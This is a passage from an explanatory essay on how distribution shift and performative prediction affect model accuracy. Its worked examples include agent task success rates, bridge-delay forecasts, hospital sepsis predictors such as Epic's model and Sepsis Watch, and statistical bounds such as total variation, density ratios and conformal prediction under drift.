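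Tasks also differ in ways the formula leaves out. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent, even chance of success, the agent would succeed all six times on only one task in 64. If we assume even chances on just the mixed tasks, the correlation between two runs of the same task is about two thirds. By the design effect, six runs of one task then give about as much information as 1.4 runs of separate tasks.

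Company data on real work have a similar pattern. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. If agents failed at a constant rate over the course of a task, doubling its length would square the chance of success, and 46 percent would fall to about 21 percent. The actual decline is much smaller, which we would expect if agents can do some kinds of work reliably and other kinds hardly at all. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

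These figures are also far below what a horizon of 27 hours might suggest. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The long horizons are evidence about tasks like METR's, but the tasks OpenAI's researchers work on come from a different distribution.

### Predictions that change what they predict

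An agent's actions affect the later steps of its own run, and a widely used prediction can affect the whole population it describes. Researchers call such predictions *performative*. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) gives the examples of traffic forecasts that change drivers' routes and crime forecasts that change where police are sent. Spam filters also change the messages they receive when senders reword them to get past the filters.

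Suppose an app forecasts the delay at a bridge, and drivers who see a long forecast take another road. Without a forecast the delay is 30 minutes, and each minute of forecast delay reduces the actual delay by half a minute. The developers collect excellent records from before the launch and forecast 30 minutes. The actual delay is then only 15 minutes, and more records from before the launch would not have prevented the error. They retrain on the new data and forecast 15, which raises the delay to 22.5. Further rounds of retraining produce delays of 18.75 and then about 20.6, and the forecasts eventually settle at 20 minutes, which is then also the actual delay.

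The forecasts would not settle if drivers reacted more strongly. Suppose the delay is 50 minutes minus one and a half times the forecast. A forecast of 20 would again be exactly right, but a forecast of 22 produces a delay of 17. Retraining then gives a forecast of 17, which produces a delay of 24.5, and a forecast of 24.5 produces a delay of 13.25. Each retraining overshoots by more than the last. Bernoulli told Leibniz that one should make new observations when the urn changes, but here a forecast based on new observations changes the delays again.

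*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general condition for retraining to settle. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that results when people use that model. Each retraining chooses the parameters that do best on the data the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

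Three quantities matter. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most that the distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters do, and $\gamma$ is the least curvature the loss has as the parameters vary. Retraining is certain to settle if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

In the bridge example with squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the threshold is 1. A driver reaction of half a minute is below it, and a reaction of a minute and a half is above it. The paper also shows that retraining can fail to settle if the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature. In practice, developers rarely know how strongly people will react to a model before they release it, because their data were collected before it was in use.

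*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining settles in a broader class of problems when it uses data from several earlier rounds as well as the latest one. At the bridge with the strongly reacting drivers, the swings die out if the forecast is the average delay of the last two rounds.

A model that has settled is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might do better on the data that it would produce. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest risk of any model, when the sensitivity is between half the threshold and the threshold. Ordinary retraining cannot detect this, because it compares every candidate on data that the current model produced. If police patrol where a model predicts crime and record more offences because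 they are there, the new records will support the prediction and contain little about what patrols elsewhere would have found.

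## The ways an environment can change, shown in hospital sepsis predictors

Forecasts and filters can alter their own environments, but many environments change for unrelated reasons. For example, a hospital may open a cancer ward, a health agency may redefine a disease, or a company may sell a model to hospitals that supplied none of its training data. The effect on a fixed rule depends on which part of the distribution changes.

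### Four kinds of change

Suppose that $x$ is a patient's record and $y$ is the right answer to whether the patient has a certain illness. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

Here $P(x)$ is how common each record is, and $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely a patient with that record is to be ill. The other split uses $P(y)$, how common the illness is, and $P(x\mid y)$, how common each record is among ill patients and among healthy ones.

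In *covariate shift*, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The new cancer ward brings in more patients with complicated records, but the probability of sepsis given any particular record is unchanged. A fixed rule therefore has the same error rate on each record as before, and its risk changes only because the mix of records has changed. A rule that already gave the most probable answer for every record would still be the best one available. Few learned rules are that good, and they may fit poorly the kinds of record that were rare in the training data. Testers who know how much more or less common each record has become can reweight their old results to estimate the rule's new risk.

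In *label shift*, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. During an outbreak, more patients are ill, but ill patients have the same symptoms as before. The rule still catches the same share of ill patients and raises false alarms for the same share of healthy ones. However, the share of alarms that are correct rises a great deal, as a worked example will show.

*Concept shift* is a change in the right answer for a given record. If a health agency redefines sepsis, the same record can need a different answer after the change. There is no limit to how far a rule's accuracy can fall. If every right answer were reversed, a rule that was right 95 percent of the time would be right 5 percent of the time. The records may look exactly as they did before, so only newly labelled cases can reveal the problem.

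The last possibility is a *loss of shared support*, where the new environment produces records that the old one never did, like the green balls from the second barrel. The rule will still return an answer for these records, but its past results are no evidence about whether that answer is right.

In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) use a similar classification for medical images and add *conditional shift*, which usually means a change in $P(x\mid y)$, such as when the same tumour looks different on another scanner. Hospitals can differ in all of these ways at once.

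### An alarm where illness is rare

Suppose a test detects 90 percent of ill patients (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90 percent of healthy ones (its *specificity*). Its developers try it on 1,000 people, half of them ill. It raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90 percent of its alarms are right.

A clinic then uses the test to screen 1,000 people of whom only 10 are ill. It catches 9 of them, but it also raises an alarm for 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are right, or about 8 percent. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a share $\pi$ of patients who are ill, the share of alarms that are right is

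$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

Doctors call this share the *positive predictive value*. The test is right for 90 percent of people in both groups, so a developer who reported only its accuracy would notice no difference.

The example also shows that label shift, unlike covariate shift, changes $P(y\mid x)$. A positive result meant a 90 percent chance of illness in the first group and an 8 percent chance in the second. One number, the new rate of illness, is enough to correct for this. The odds of illness before the test fell from 1:1 to 1:99, so the odds after a positive result fell from 9:1 to 9:99, which is an 8 percent chance. Concept shift in general has no such simple correction, because the right answers may change differently for every record.

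### Rules that agree on every past case

The old cases alone cannot identify the one rule that is right everywhere. If they could, any kind of change would do less harm. Yudkowsky objected to Hibbard that many rules fit the same labelled examples, and we can count how many.

A picture of 256 by 256 pixels, each black or white, has 65,536 pixels. There are therefore $2^{65{,}536}$ possible pictures, a number with 19,729 digits. A rule for recognising something, such as a smile, accepts some pictures and rejects the others, so the number of possible rules is

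$$2^{2^{65{,}536}}.$$

*Superexponential Conceptspace*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the general version: $N$ yes-or-no properties allow $2^N$ descriptions and $2^{2^N}$ concepts.

Each labelled picture eliminates half of the rules that still fit. After a million different pictures, $2^{2^{65{,}536} - 1{,}000{,}000}$ rules remain that classify all of them correctly. For any new picture, each remaining rule that accepts it has a counterpart that rejects it and agrees with the first about every other picture, so the remaining rules split evenly. A learner with no preference among the rules would have to see every picture before it knew how to classify them all.

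Real learners have such a preference, which researchers call an *inductive bias*. Bernoulli's assumption that nature tends to follow simple curves is one example. In a neural network, the preference comes from the network's design and training procedure. The count shows that a learner's predictions on new cases depend on its preference as well as the data, so it matters whether the preference suits the world. The count doesn't show that training will probably produce a bad rule, because training doesn't pick at random from all the rules that fit.

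More data can correct a preference for the worse of two rules only if the source sometimes produces cases on which the rules disagree. In the Army's photographs, a rule that detected tanks and a rule that detected clouds agreed on every picture the source could produce, so no number of additional pictures would show which one was better. Hospital records contain a more realistic example. One rule might flag patients who are developing a dangerous infection, and another might flag patients whose doctors already suspect one. Where doctors are quick to suspect infection, the two rules flag nearly the same patients.

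### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Sepsis is a severe, organ-damaging reaction to an infection, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have adopted software that warns of sepsis. One of the most widely used programs comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. Epic trained the first version of its model on data from three health organisations, and hundreds of hospitals then installed it.

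The University of Michigan's hospital was not among those three. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model there on 38,455 hospital stays from 27,697 patients. They measured an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Calculating AUC doesn't require choosing a score that triggers an alert. AUC also doesn't depend directly on how common sepsis is, because it always compares one patient from each group. If sepsis became twice as common but septic and other patients looked the same as before, the AUC would not change, so a pure label shift cannot explain a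 fall in AUC.

With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan and raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. About one alert in eight was correct. Epic objected that this threshold was low and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The threshold was within the range Epic recommended. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUC.

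The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but objected that billing habits vary between hospitals and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. A model that predicts when clinicians will recognise sepsis can therefore be accurate by Epic's definition and still miss the patients who most need a warning.

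Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, show how much the timing matters. Across 77,582 stays at the same hospital, the model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to the patient's discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also left out scores from after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture.

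The likely reason is that the model had partly learned to detect doctors' suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they suspect an infection. In 85 percent of the stays with sepsis, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues call this *label leakage*, because information about the answer reaches the model through the treatment. Cutting the records short may also explain part of the fall to 0.47, because it left the model less data and fewer scores per patient, and the test counted only each patient's highest score.

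The range from 0.87 to 0.47 is wider than the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's, so a difference in timing could explain the whole gap. The gap would then be a concept shift, caused by testers defining the right answer differently, with no change in the patients. But Michigan's patients also differed from those at Epic's three sites. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to apply Epic's definition to Michigan's patients, or Michigan's definition to Epic's patients.

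Later work on the newer version of Epic's model confirms that such choices have large effects. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the model on the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts under three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under a CDC definition, 0.89 under the research definition called Sepsis-3, and 0.94 under one derived from a Medicare quality measure. The model did best on the Medicare definition even though it was trained on Sepsis-3. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, kept the definition fixed and compared two ways of counting predictions. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they treated every score as a separate prediction.

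### One model in nine hospitals

Differences between research teams matter less when one team tests the same model in several places. Lyons and colleagues tested the first Epic model this way in 2023, using more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

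*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each hospital, with AUCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the lowest AUCs had sepsis rates of about 12 percent, and the two with the highest had rates of 4 to 5 percent. The AUC did not always fall as the sepsis rate rose, since one hospital with a rate of 8.2 percent had an AUC of 0.70 and another with a rate of 6.5 percent had an AUC of 0.60.

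A higher rate of sepsis does not lower the AUC by itself. Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. If so, covariate shift could produce the whole pattern. Suppose, for example, that a hospital has only two kinds of patient. Those with minor complaints never have sepsis, and 10 percent of the seriously ill do. The predictor gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient with a minor complaint 98 percent of the time, but a higher score than a seriously ill patient without sepsis only 60 percent of the time.

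| | Mostly minor complaints | Mostly seriously ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with minor complaints | 80% | 20% |
| Seriously ill patients | 20% | 80% |
| Sepsis rate | 2% | 8% |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.68 |

Each kind of patient gets the same score from the model and has the same risk of sepsis in both hospitals. The second hospital has more sepsis and a lower AUC because more of its patients are seriously ill. Seriously ill patients are more likely to develop sepsis, and those without it are harder to distinguish from those with it.

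The Massachusetts data contain a similar contrast. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.92 among patients whom the emergency department treated without admitting, and 0.75 among those it admitted. Among the patients who most needed immediate attention, it was 0.74. The overall AUC of 0.89 depends as much on how many people came in with minor problems as on how well the model judges difficult cases.

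Concept shift could contribute as well. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that, within a single hospital, 95.1 percent of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7 percent in intensive care. Lactate, a substance measured in the blood, was the only variable with a consistent association across all nine departments. The same reading may therefore indicate a different risk of sepsis in different departments. But statistical significance also depends on the number of patients, so a smaller department would show fewer significant associations even if the underlying associations were equally strong.

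Some definitions of sepsis require that a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a hospital that orders them readily will record sepsis in patients whom another hospital would not count. The AUC alone cannot distinguish this from a change in the mix of patients. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare patients with similar records at different hospitals and see whether the same share was recorded as having sepsis.

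Patel and colleagues combined the nine hospitals with the two Michigan studies and estimated an average AUC of 0.65, with a 95 percent interval of 0.61 to 0.70. They attributed 99.7 percent of the variation between the results to real differences rather than chance. Although the average draws on 922,754 encounters, nine of its eleven results come from the study by Lyons and colleagues, and the other two come from one hospital in overlapping periods. The interval is for the average AUC across hospitals of this kind, so it is a poor guide to the AUC at a new one. Five of the nine hospitals had an AUC outside the interval, even though their results were among those used to calculate it.

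### Sepsis Watch moves from Duke to Ohio

Sepsis Watch, a neural network from Duke University, did much better when tested at other hospitals. Duke's researchers trained it on 2014 and 2015 records from their own hospital in North Carolina. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Across 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021, its AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

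The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* describes two features of the test that probably helped. Valan and colleagues used an existing definition of sepsis based on vital signs, laboratory results and an order for a blood culture, so billing habits could not affect which patients counted as having sepsis. They also followed patients from their arrival in an emergency department and counted only the first 36 hours. Emergency departments see many people with minor complaints, which tends to raise the AUC, as it did in Massachusetts. The comparison with Epic's first model therefore reflects differences in the patients and the definition of sepsis as well as in the models. It is also unclear whether Sepsis Watch gained or lost accuracy in the move, because the preprint gives figures for Duke that range from 0.83 to 0.943.

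The results show that a large change of place and time does not always ruin a model. The test years included COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. Whether this amounts to a loss of shared support depends on the model's inputs, because many COVID-19 patients may have had temperatures, heart rates and blood results like those of earlier patients.

When Valan and colleagues set each site's threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the site with the highest AUC, 0.960, had the lowest share of correct alerts, 16.3 percent. The largest site had a lower AUC, 0.919, but 23.9 percent of its alerts were correct. Label shift is the natural explanation, since sepsis is probably rarer at the first site, an emergency department with no hospital attached.

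### Epic's newer model, tuned to each hospital

Epic responded to the meta-analysis by pointing out that most of the studies covered its first-generation models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said the current sepsis model has built-in tools for adapting it to each site. Epic released this version in 2022, and hospitals can adjust its parameters using data from their own past patients.

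In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition in all four. They set the model's threshold in each system to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold score | Share of alerts that were right |
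|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The last column shows label shift. The model ranked patients better at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but a smaller share of its MetroHealth alerts were correct because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

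The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of septic patients ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems. Differences in how common sepsis was cannot alone explain this range. If the systems had used an identical model and differed only in that respect, septic patients would have had the same spread of scores everywhere, and one threshold would have worked at every site. Either the septic patients differed or local tuning had changed the meaning of the scores, and the published results do not show which. In both cases, a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

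Michigan and Oregon contributed only specialist referral centres, and the AUC was lower there than at the systems that included community or safety-net hospitals. Wong and colleagues suggest that these centres have more complex patients and more infections that begin in hospital, which are harder to predict. This again fits covariate shift. But the sites also differed in how quickly they ran blood counts. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that period. This removed 9.8 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1 percent at Michigan, and could have affected the AUC differently at each site.

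The model may also have affected the results of its own test. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 uses those orders to help identify a case. The alert can therefore make its own prediction more likely to count as correct, as a crime forecast can. Wong and colleagues think the effect was limited, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and the hospitals already used alerts from the old model.

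The old model kept running in the background, and its AUC at the four sites was between 0.65 and 0.84. The new model did better at every site. Easier patients cannot explain the improvement, because both models scored the same people. It could have come from the new design, the local tuning or both. All four systems had tuned the new model before the test began, so the results do not show how well it would work at a hospital that installed it without first tuning it on its own data.

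## How much a known distance between two distributions allows

The sepsis predictors lost a lot of accuracy in some new hospitals and little in others. If we know how far apart the old and new distributions are, we can calculate an upper bound on the loss in advance. The bound holds for any fixed rule, but its usefulness depends on how distance is measured and how common failures are.

### The total variation bound

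The *total variation distance* between a source $P$ and a target $Q$ is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no case can come from both. If a worker replaces 5 of every 100 balls in a barrel, the distance between the old and new contents is at most 0.05, whatever colours the new balls are.

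Suppose a rule either passes or fails each case. A failure is then an event, so its probability can change by no more than the distance. For graded losses between 0 and 1, the average loss equals the probability that the loss exceeds a threshold $u$, averaged over all thresholds:

$$R_P(f) = \int_0^1 P(\ell > u)\,du.$$

Each of those probabilities changes by at most the distance, and so does their average. Therefore

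$$|R_Q(f) - R_P(f)| \le d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

A case here includes its right answer, so the bound covers covariate, label and concept shift alike.

A tester who counted 30 failures in 1,000 cases can add the distance to the sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality, which was 4.3 points. If the target is within 0.05 of the source, its failure rate is at most 3 + 4.3 + 5 = 12.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A million source draws would shrink the sampling error to about 0.1 points but would not reduce the 5 points for the distance.

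The bound assumes the worst case, in which every changed ball is red. The extra newsletters at the marketing firm amount to a distance of 0.4, so the bound allows the risk of the university's spam filter to rise from 3 percent to as much as 43 percent there. It rose only to 11 percent because the filter sorts most newsletters correctly.

Other distances give different limits. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the *Hellinger distance* $H$, which also runs from 0 to 1 and satisfies

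$$H^2 = 1 - \sum_z \sqrt{P(z)\,Q(z)}.$$

Their limit depends on the variance of the loss as well as its average. For a rule that fails on a share $p$ of source cases, and a target within Hellinger distance $\rho$, the failure rate is at most

$$p + 2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)\,p(1-p)} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2p),$$

as long as $\rho$ is not too large. With $p = 0.03$ and $\rho = 0.1$ this is 9.6 percent. Two distributions at that Hellinger distance can have a total variation distance of up to 0.14, which would only limit the rate to about 17 percent. The method needs nothing from the model except its losses, and Weber and colleagues applied it to large networks that classify photographs. It gives a limit for each distance a tester is willing to assume, but the tester still has to justify the assumption.

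### Rare failures and the density ratio

Adding the distance to the risk gives a weak bound when failures are rare. At a distance of 0.02, a failure rate of 0.1 percent may rise to 2.1 percent, 21 times as high, because the 2 percent of cases that changed could all be failures.

A bound on the *density ratio* $w(z) = Q(z)/P(z)$ does better. This is how many times more likely a case is under the target than under the source. If it never exceeds $B$, then

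$$R_Q(f) = \sum_z Q(z)\,\ell(z) = \sum_z P(z)\,w(z)\,\ell(z) \le B\,R_P(f).$$

If no input is more than 5 times as likely in the target environment as in the source, a failure rate of 0.1 percent in the source can rise to at most 0.5 percent in the target. By the rule of three, a tester who saw no failures in 3,000 source draws could therefore be 95 percent confident that the target rate is at most about 0.5 percent.

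This bound can be useful even when the total variation distance is large. Suppose a chatbot's test covers 100 topics equally, but its users ask about only 20 of them, also equally. Each of those topics is five times as common as it was in the test, so the ratio is at most 5, although the distance is 0.8. The ratio is less useful for common failures. If the failure rate in the test is 30 percent, the bound is 150 percent, and no failure rate can exceed 100 percent anyway.

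A new colour of ball also makes the ratio infinite, even when the total variation distance is small. If one ball in a thousand in the second barrel is green and the first barrel had none, the distance may be only 0.001. A tester who knows the share of green balls can count them all as failures and apply the ratio to the rest. If the ratio for the other colours is at most 5, the limit becomes 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 percent. The tester has to learn the share of green balls from something other than the first barrel.

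### Reweighting the old draws

A tester who knows the density ratio of every case, and not only its maximum, can estimate the target risk from source draws. *Importance weighting* counts each case in proportion to its ratio:

$$\hat R_Q = \frac{\sum_i w(z_i)\,\ell(z_i)}{\sum_i w(z_i)}.$$

Each source case is weighted by the ratio of its frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, so a case twice as common in the target counts double. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, covariate shift and label shift are the main situations where people can estimate these ratios. The ratio depends only on the input under covariate shift and only on the answer under label shift, so estimating it doesn't require knowing how inputs and answers are related.

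Even when the ratios are known exactly, the old samples may contain little information about the target. Suppose 1 percent of the requests used to test a chatbot are in Spanish, and the company then launches the chatbot in a market where half of requests are. For 1,000 test requests, the weights are as follows.

| | Share of source | Share of target | Weight of each request | Requests in the test | Total weight |
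|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1% | 50% | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Other languages | 99% | 50% | 0.505 | 990 | 500 |

Half of the estimate now depends on ten requests. The usual formula for the effective sample size gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{10\times 50^2 + 990\times 0.505^2} \approx 40.$$

With 40 draws, Hoeffding's margin is about 21 points instead of 4.3. The company would need about 25,000 test requests from the old mix to learn as much as it would from 1,000 from the new one. A bound on the density ratio also limits this loss. If the ratio never exceeds $B$, then $n$ source draws are worth roughly $n/B$ target draws or more, so with a ratio of at most 5, 1,000 source draws would be worth at least about 200 target draws.

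The formula can also mislead because it uses only the weights of the cases the tester drew. If Spanish requests made up 0.1 percent of the source, a sample of 1,000 draws would have a 37 percent chance of including none. If it included none, all the weights would be equal and the formula would give 1,000, even though the sample would contain no examples from half of the target.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that weighted estimates have a large variance and that the method does not apply where the source fails to cover the target, which is typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. Developers also use weights to train new rules, and this can make those rules worse. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) constructed pairs of tasks that look identical in the training data,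 but where weighting the source inputs to match unlabelled target inputs greatly improves the learned rule in one task and ruins it in the other.

### Prediction sets when the data drift

Conformal prediction requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, so a change in the mix of cases can break its guarantee. The courier company's ranges were right for 95 percent of city deliveries and 45 percent of rural ones. If the rural share rose from a tenth to a half, the share of all deliveries for which the ranges were right would fall from 90 percent to 70 percent. If the company knows the new mix, it can give each rural record nine times the weight of a city record and recalculate the width of its ranges. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weighting by density ratio restores the 90 percent guarantee as long as every ratio is finite.

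Often the company will know only that its older records are less relevant. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a result for this situation. The company chooses a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of its $n$ records, without looking at the data. The new delivery gets a weight of 1 and counts as an infinitely large error, as a precaution. The company then sorts the errors and goes up the list until the weights reach 90 percent of their total. The error at that point sets the width of the range. With a target rate of $1-\alpha$, the chance that the range contains the true time is at least

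$$1 - \alpha - \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $Z$ is the whole sequence of deliveries, including the new one, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with delivery $i$ and the new delivery swapped. If the deliveries are independent, $d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions those two deliveries came from.

The proof extends the argument about ranks. Deliveries with errors beyond the chosen point make up at most 10 percent of the total weight, and the range misses the true time only if the new delivery is one of them. If the deliveries were exchangeable, swapping the new delivery with an old one would not change the probability of a miss. Without exchangeability, a swap can change that probability by at most the distance between the original and swapped sequences, and the bound adds up these changes.

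Suppose the company has 99 records. The 50 oldest come from distributions at a distance of 0.1 from today's, and the other 49 from distributions at a distance of 0.01. With equal weights, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\,(50\times 0.1 + 49\times 0.01)}{100} = 0.11,$$

which guarantees 79 percent. If the company gives the old records no weight, the loss is at most 2 × 49 × 0.01/50 = 0.02, which guarantees 88 percent. It pays for this with a smaller sample, which makes the width less stable. Giving every record a weight of zero would remove the loss entirely, but the range would then have to include every possible time.

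Weights that shrink by a constant factor $\rho$ with each step into the past suit a gradual drift. If each step back adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the distance from today's distribution, the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$, regardless of how long the record is. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.99$, this is 2 percentage points. The same weights also limit the loss from a sudden change. If the distribution changed 300 deliveries ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percentage points, even if the earlier records are worthless.

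The theorem doesn't require the sequence as a whole to be nearly exchangeable. For example, a coin's chance of heads might alternate between 49 and 51 percent. Any two tosses have nearly the same distribution, so conformal prediction loses at most 4 percentage points of coverage. With enough tosses, one could still detect the alternation almost with certainty, so the sequence's distribution is close to the maximum distance from that of any exchangeable sequence.

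Barber and colleagues tested the method on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, aiming for 90 percent coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 85.2 percent, and shrinking weights achieved 89.0. When they shuffled the records into random order, the ordinary method achieved 89.9 percent, so the drift had caused the shortfall. In a harder experiment, on the 2020 US presidential election, they used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the Democratic vote elsewhere. The ordinary method achieved 74.3 percent. Giving more weight to counties with similar age, income and education raised this only to 82.0, so similarity in these traits evidently did not make the counties exchangeable. No one could have used the theorem to predict the size of the shortfall without knowing the distances.

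Like the total variation bound, the theorem is weak for rare failures. If the company wants ranges that are right 99.9 percent of the time, and each record's distribution is 0.02 from today's, the guarantee falls to about 96 percent. Barber and colleagues give an alternative for independent records that mostly come from today's distribution. If 2 percent of them come from anywhere else, the bound on the miss rate rises only from 0.1 percent to 0.1/0.98, or 0.102 percent. This is again a density-ratio bound, since no kind of delivery can be more than 1/0.98 times as common today as in the records. It gives no protection if today's deliveries include a kind that the records lack.

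### Unlabelled cases from the target

Companies can often collect new cases long before anyone knows the right answers. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) use such cases to estimate how much a shift will reduce coverage. They compare distributions of the scores that conformal prediction assigns to answers, partly by the *Wasserstein distance*. This is the smallest average distance that the scores in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the moves that achieve this minimum.

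A classifier scores every possible label for a photograph, so even when the photograph is unlabelled, the right answer's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. From a few hundred unlabelled photographs, the method builds one distribution from the lowest scores and another from the highest, and the true distribution of the right answers' scores must lie between them. This gives an upper bound on the coverage gap, averaged over all target rates from 0 to 100 percent. The method then weights the old labelled cases to make this bound as small as possible.

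Correia and Louizos tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, fog and other corruptions, again aiming for 90 percent coverage. At the highest severity, ordinary prediction sets contained the right label only 30 percent of the time. The new method raised this to 75 percent and a variant raised it to 84, while weighting by an estimated density ratio achieved only 48. A rival method, which enlarges the sets when the model's predictions are uncertain, reached 86 percent on the most corrupted photographs. When the mix of labels changed too, its coverage fell to 31 percent, while the variant's stayed at 84. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the new method and its variant raised coverage from 80 percent to 85 and 88.

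The better coverage came from much larger sets, which at the highest severity grew from about 3 labels to between 150 and 270, out of 1,000. A method that knew the right labels needed about 340 to reach 90 percent coverage, so the large sets are not a fault of the weights.

These results are average improvements, not guarantees of 90 percent coverage. The bound applies to the average gap over all target rates, so the gap at any one rate can be larger. The variant replaces the lowest and highest scores with the scores of labels drawn in two ways, and the true distribution usually, but not always, lay between them. The bound is also often loose, partly because any valid bound computed from unlabelled cases must allow for a concept shift, which those cases cannot reveal. Correia and Louizos warn that their weights can reduce coverage when there is little or no shift, and advise testers to check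 for a shift first.

### Why the distance is rarely known

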